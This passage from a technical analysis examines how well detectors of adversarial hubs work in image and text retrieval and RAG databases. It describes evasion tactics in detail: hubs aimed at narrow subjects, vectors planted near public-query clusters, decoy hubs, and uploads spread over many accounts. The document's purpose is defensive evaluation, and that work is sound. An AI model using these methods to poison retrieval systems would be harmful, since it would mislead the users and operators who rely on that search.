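In the gallery of 5,010 images, a budget of 0.4% flagged one harmless image for every hub. Larger galleries have more harmless images flagged per hub, because the budget grows with the gallery while a single universal hub can be enough for an attack. At half a minute per item, reviewing even the smallest budget in the table takes more than eight hours per scan.

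A fixed score threshold would avoid most of this work. A threshold of 10 would have flagged none of the clean passages. An operator could choose the threshold by planting a few test hubs in a copy of the gallery and comparing their scores with those of the real items.

### Counting at upload

A periodic scan leaves a new hub in place until the next run. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* lists checks during indexing as future work, and Pathak and Sharma have built one. For each probe q_j, their system stores τ_j, the similarity of the item currently in place k. A new item d would enter the top k for that probe if its similarity exceeded τ_j, so its hub rate is

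h(d) = (number of probes with sim(d, q_j) > τ_j) / (number of probes)

No search is necessary. If the rate is too high, the system holds the item for review. Otherwise, it adds the item and updates the stored thresholds. On a laptop, this took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to process each document.

The researchers set the limit so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. This held back 86% of the natural hubs in one collection and 94% in another, and they conclude that the hub rate alone can't separate natural hubs from deliberate ones. But that seems to depend on the limit. In their own tests, hubs aimed at one topic, but not hidden from other queries, came up for 21% of the probes, compared with 0.29% for natural hubs at the 99th percentile. A limit of 1% of probes would therefore spare nearly all the natural hubs and still stop this attack. The lower limit is necessary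 only against attackers who hide their hubs from unrelated queries.

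## Where hubness statistics miss a hub

A hit count depends on the probe queries as much as on the item. A hub that comes up in every search for surfers, and in no others, gets no hits from a scan whose probes include nothing about surfing. If a share s of the M probes concern the hub's subject, and the hub is in the top k for a share f of those, its expected number of hits is

M × s × f

The value of s is 1 for a universal hub and 0.001 for a hub for a subject that accounts for one search in a thousand. In the second case, a scan with 1,000 probes would hit even a perfect hub only once on average, and would miss it completely 37% of the time.

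### Hubs aimed at one subject

The table applies the formula to a hub that appears in the top 20 for every probe on its subject and for no other probes. The calculation uses 10,000 probes and the invented baseline from the previous section, a median of 30 hits and a MAD of 12.

| Share of probes on the subject | Hits | Robust z-score |
|---|---|---|
| All (universal hub) | 10,000 | 560 |
| 1 in 40 | 250 | 12.4 |
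| 1 in 101 | 99 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | −1.1 |

The last three rows correspond to the 40 COCO subjects and 101 Food-101 subjects in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, and to the 1,000 caption clusters of Zhang and colleagues. With its threshold of 5, the scanner would flag a hub for one of the COCO subjects but miss a hub for one of the Food-101 subjects. A hub for one of the 1,000 clusters would get fewer hits than the median image.

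*Adversarial Hubness Detector* reports a test with ten hubs aimed at one subject and 15 universal hubs that counted as harmless. The reviewer could inspect only ten items, and all ten were universal hubs, so recall was 0%. The ranking as a whole was still nearly perfect, with an AUC of 0.995. The paper concludes that the scanner did detect the targeted hubs, but universal hubs took all ten review places.

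If the gallery had about 5,000 items, like the paper's other image galleries, an AUC of 0.995 would mean that about 25 harmless items outranked the average targeted hub. The universal hubs account for only 15 of them, which leaves about ten ordinary items. A reviewer would probably have had to check a few dozen items to find most of the hubs.

Natural hubs are far weaker than these universal hubs, so a harmless item is unlikely to be as strong by accident. But an attacker could plant conspicuous hubs as decoys, and the paper mentions disruptive planted items as future work. The operator's best response is to delete the items the first scan finds and scan again, because the targeted hubs will then rank higher.

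### Scanning one subject at a time

Recall rose to 100% when the scanner used only probes on the attacked subject, but the researchers knew which subject that was. An operator who doesn't know has to scan every subject, which multiplies the review work and leaves fewer probes for each scan.

The next table shows the reviewing effort for a gallery of 5,000 images and 10,000 probes, both divided evenly among the subjects. The reviewer looks at ten images per subject. The last column compares a perfect hub's hits with those of the average image on the same subject, assuming that other subjects' images enter a probe's top 20 only when its own subject has too few images to fill it.

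| Subjects | Images per subject | Probes per subject | Images to read | Hub's hits compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 125 | 250 | 400 | 6.3 times |
| 101 | 50 | 99 | 1,010 | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 10,000 | The same |

At half a minute per image, reviewing 400 images takes more than three hours and reviewing 1,010 takes more than eight. With 1,000 subjects, the reviewer would read the equivalent of the whole gallery twice.

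Narrow subjects also make the hub harder to detect. If only five images show a subject, all five are in the top 20 for every probe on it, and the hub's count is no higher than theirs. Counting only the probes for which an image ranks first would help, but ten probes are still very few. The operator also has to guess how the attacker defined the subject, since a hub aimed at beach holidays may get its hits from several of the operator's categories. Scanning only the subjects that advertisers would pay for takes less computation but leaves the rest unchecked.

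### Text search, where one overall count was enough

Pathak and Sharma tested checks at upload and found that separate counts for each topic added nothing. They reran the Cisco scanner on their 100,000 texts, and both its global mode and its topic-by-topic mode found every planted hub. They then penalized the attacker when a hub appeared in searches on other topics, and increased the penalty step by step. The attacker aimed the hubs at queries that the defender did not use as probes.

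| Penalty | Probes that return the hub | Target-topic queries that return it | Caught by overall count | Caught by per-topic count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 25% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 7% | 35.5% | 34.2% |

The attacker could avoid detection by the overall count only if the hub stopped appearing in most of the searches it was made for. Pathak and Sharma link this to the direction that all queries share. Across five text encoders, the average cosine between a topic's centroid and the overall centroid ranged from 0.47 to 0.96, so moving a hub towards one topic also moves it towards queries in general.

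Both counts caught only 58% of the topic hubs with the encoder E5-large. In a collection of COVID-19 research with only 50 queries, both could miss an effective hub, and the per-topic count did worse than the overall one. Genuine documents in such a narrow field already come up for many of the queries, which raises the level a hub must exceed to be caught. The good results also depend on a very strict limit of about four hits from 5,571 probes, the same limit that held back most of the natural hubs.

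Image search may favour the attacker more than text search does. A text hub competes with texts that also point partly in the queries' shared direction, so it probably ranks lower if it moves away from that direction. Ordinary images have almost no component in that direction, so by the earlier estimate an image hub made with a penalty could rank highly for queries on its subject and rarely appear for other queries. Nobody has tested this with real images, so the result for text is weak grounds for relying on one overall count in an image gallery.

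### Probes taken from the stored items

Li and colleagues built a simple detector for text databases, which takes its probes from the database itself:

1. Divide the stored vectors into clusters and draw 0.1% of each cluster as probes, with a minimum of one per cluster.
2. Retrieve the nearest neighbours of each probe and count how often each stored vector comes up.
3. Take the median of the counts, leaving out vectors that never came up.
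4. Delete every vector whose count is more than twice that median.

If ten vectors have the counts 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, the median of the non-zero counts is 2. The limit is 4, so the detector deletes only the vector with a count of 9. Leaving out the zeros avoids the median of zero that causes problems for the robust z-score in large collections.

They tested it against two versions of their attack, both of which plant vectors at cluster centres. In the version described earlier, the attacker clusters the database's own vectors. In the other, the attacker has no access to the database and instead clusters queries from public data sets, embedded with the same encoder. The table gives the planted vectors' share of top-ten results.

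| Collection | Centres from stored data, before → after detection | Centres from public queries, before → after detection |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% → 7.1% | 93.4% → 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% → 1.5% | 39.0% → 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% → 1.6% | 81.5% → 68.1% |

The detector nearly eliminated the first attack, and recall in the top ten stayed between 94.5% and 96.3%. The second attack, in which the attacker knew less about the database, was much harder to stop. The detector did almost nothing against it on HotpotQA and little on Natural Questions.

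Li and colleagues attribute this to a gap between queries and documents, which exists even though both are text. Questions and short search phrases from different data sets tend to lie in similar regions of the space, away from the documents. A vector planted among the questions is close to users' queries but far from the stored documents, so probes drawn from the documents rarely return it. The attack depends on the same gap. It took more than 30% of the top-ten places in 10 of 14 collections and failed in the other four, where queries and documents nearly overlapped.

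SeCon-RAG, a filter that flags vectors too close to a cluster's centre, had the same weakness. With 10,000 clusters on HotpotQA, it flagged 98.3% of the vectors made from stored data but 13.5% of those made from public queries. TrustRAG, which splits each user's ten results into two groups and flags the denser one, flagged 73.7% and 58.3% respectively. It may have caught more of the vectors made from public queries than SeCon-RAG did because it works on the results of real queries. But planted vectors filled so many of the ten places that only one to three genuine documents were left after filtering, and the planted vectors stayed in the database.

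A defender could remedy this by adding public queries to the probes, since the defender can download the same data sets as the attacker. Li and colleagues did not test this. Speed would not be an obstacle with an approximate index, which let their detector finish in less than 17 seconds on each collection, compared with up to seven hours for exact search.

The number of real queries matters as well as their kind. Pathak and Sharma compared each document's retrieval rate on their probe queries with its retrieval count over all their queries. The rank correlation was 0.77 when about half the queries served as probes, and 0.98 when all of them did.

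### What this implies for image galleries

The modality gap should make the same problem worse when a scanner takes its probes from an image gallery, though this is inferred from measured similarities and has not been tested.

Caption probes should reveal a universal hub easily, because it is far more similar to captions than an ordinary image is. With image probes, the hub would look ordinary at best, because by the earlier calculation for a second bank made of images, it can be only slightly more similar to other images than they are to one another. It might get even fewer hits than an ordinary photograph, because an image must be much more similar to a probe than average to enter its top 20, and the hub doesn't closely resemble any particular photograph. Even the hubs that Zhang and colleagues aimed at image queries seldom ranked first.

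Existing tests don't show whether image probes can find a hub aimed at captions. The scanner in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* found the universal hubs planted in COCO and Food-101, but the paper does not specify whether those hubs were aimed at texts or images. Food-101 has class names but no captions, so its 25,000 queries were probably images. The experiments may therefore show only that image probes find hubs aimed at image queries. The tests by Li and colleagues and by Pathak and Sharma used only text.

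The best evidence that captions reveal such a hub is that querybank normalisation, a score correction, removed ImageBind's universal hub from first place for every caption. The correction could do this only because the captions in its bank were close to the hub. A defender should therefore test an image gallery with real text searches, preferably from the site's own logs.

A new site without search logs could use borrowed captions as test queries. In the invented figures given earlier, a hub aimed at COCO captions would have an average similarity of about 0.33 to video descriptions and 0.22 to bird descriptions, still far above an ordinary image's. Borrowed captions would therefore probably reveal a universal hub even if they match the site's searches poorly, but they would reveal a hub aimed at one subject only if they included that subject.

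### Many planted items

Planting more hubs makes each one harder to find. In the scanner's tests described earlier, the AUC averaged 1.00 when hubs made up at most 2% of the items but fell to 0.82 at 30%. The median-based score gave consistent results at different levels of contamination on COCO but not on program code or medical abstracts, although Chang and colleagues write in Cisco's announcement that its results were consistent.

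A shift in the baseline cannot explain the falling AUC, but it matters when a detector uses a fixed limit. Suppose 100 items come up at least once in a scan with Li and colleagues' detector, and 60 of them are planted. Each planted item has ten hits, and the others have fewer. The median is then 10 and the limit is 20, so the detector deletes nothing.

The Cisco scanner has a different weakness by default, because it flags a fixed share of the gallery. If 250 of 5,000 images are hubs, its two risk levels together flag only about 100 images, so the first scan misses about 150 hubs even if the ranking is perfect. Repeated scans would find the rest. The attacker could hide the surge in uploads by spreading them over many accounts and months.

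### Attackers who know the detector

Neither *Adversarial Hubness Detector* nor Li and colleagues tested an attacker who optimises against the detector. The scanner's test hubs were made without regard to how it works, and the paper lists adaptive attackers among its limitations. The public-query attack defeats the detector of Li and colleagues without being designed to, so an attack designed for that purpose would probably do at least as well.

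The attacker in Pathak and Sharma's penalty experiment took a step in this direction by trying to stay out of unrelated searches. Their later paper, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), goes further by considering an attacker who knows the encoder, the probes and the limit, and spreads the attack over several texts aimed at a single query. None of the texts is a hub, so counting hits does not expose them. The best classifier Pathak and Sharma could train on information available at upload caught 4.2% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

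The 4.2% figure depends on which documents the attacks are compared with. The classifier separated attacks perfectly from ordinary batches of related documents, but it failed when the comparison included genuine documents whose embeddings the researchers had moved to equally sparse regions of the space. How often genuine uploads land in such regions is unknown, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of performance in practice.

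A detector that also observed users' searches caught all the attacks at the same false-positive rate. It looks for recently added groups of documents that come up for one query and almost no others. Its signal weakens if the attacked query is popular, or if the attacker adds the documents slowly or sends fake searches.

This detector would not replace hit counts in an image gallery, because the two methods detect opposite patterns. A hub aimed at a popular subject comes up for many different real queries, just as a good new photograph would, so the detector would accept it as a legitimate upload.

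In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) added groups of texts aimed at a whole topic to a collection of two million documents and found that existing defences did not effectively stop them.

### What a sound test would include

A convincing test for image search would use images an attacker could upload, whose pixels have been changed, within a stated limit, to match captions. The detector would scan the same gallery once with image probes and once with held-out text queries, to show how much the modality gap matters. The detector would also have to find a single hub among a million images, because the published tests plant five or more hubs in galleries of about 5,000.

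The targeted hubs should cover subjects that make up anywhere from a tenth to a thousandth of all searches, and the person running the scan should not know which subject is under attack. The number of images to inspect should be totaled across all scans, and the gallery should keep its natural hubs.

In a test of a detector, the attacker should know how the detector works and what kind of probes it uses, but not the exact probes, and should be free to make a hub appear in fewer searches to avoid detection. Recall alone is then a poor measure, because a hub that escapes by appearing in almost no searches does little harm. A better measure is the share of searches, both overall and on the target subject, in which the strongest undetected hub appears. In the penalty experiment on text, hubs that came up for 25% of their target queries escaped detection by the overall count 7.5% of the time.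 No comparable figure exists for images.
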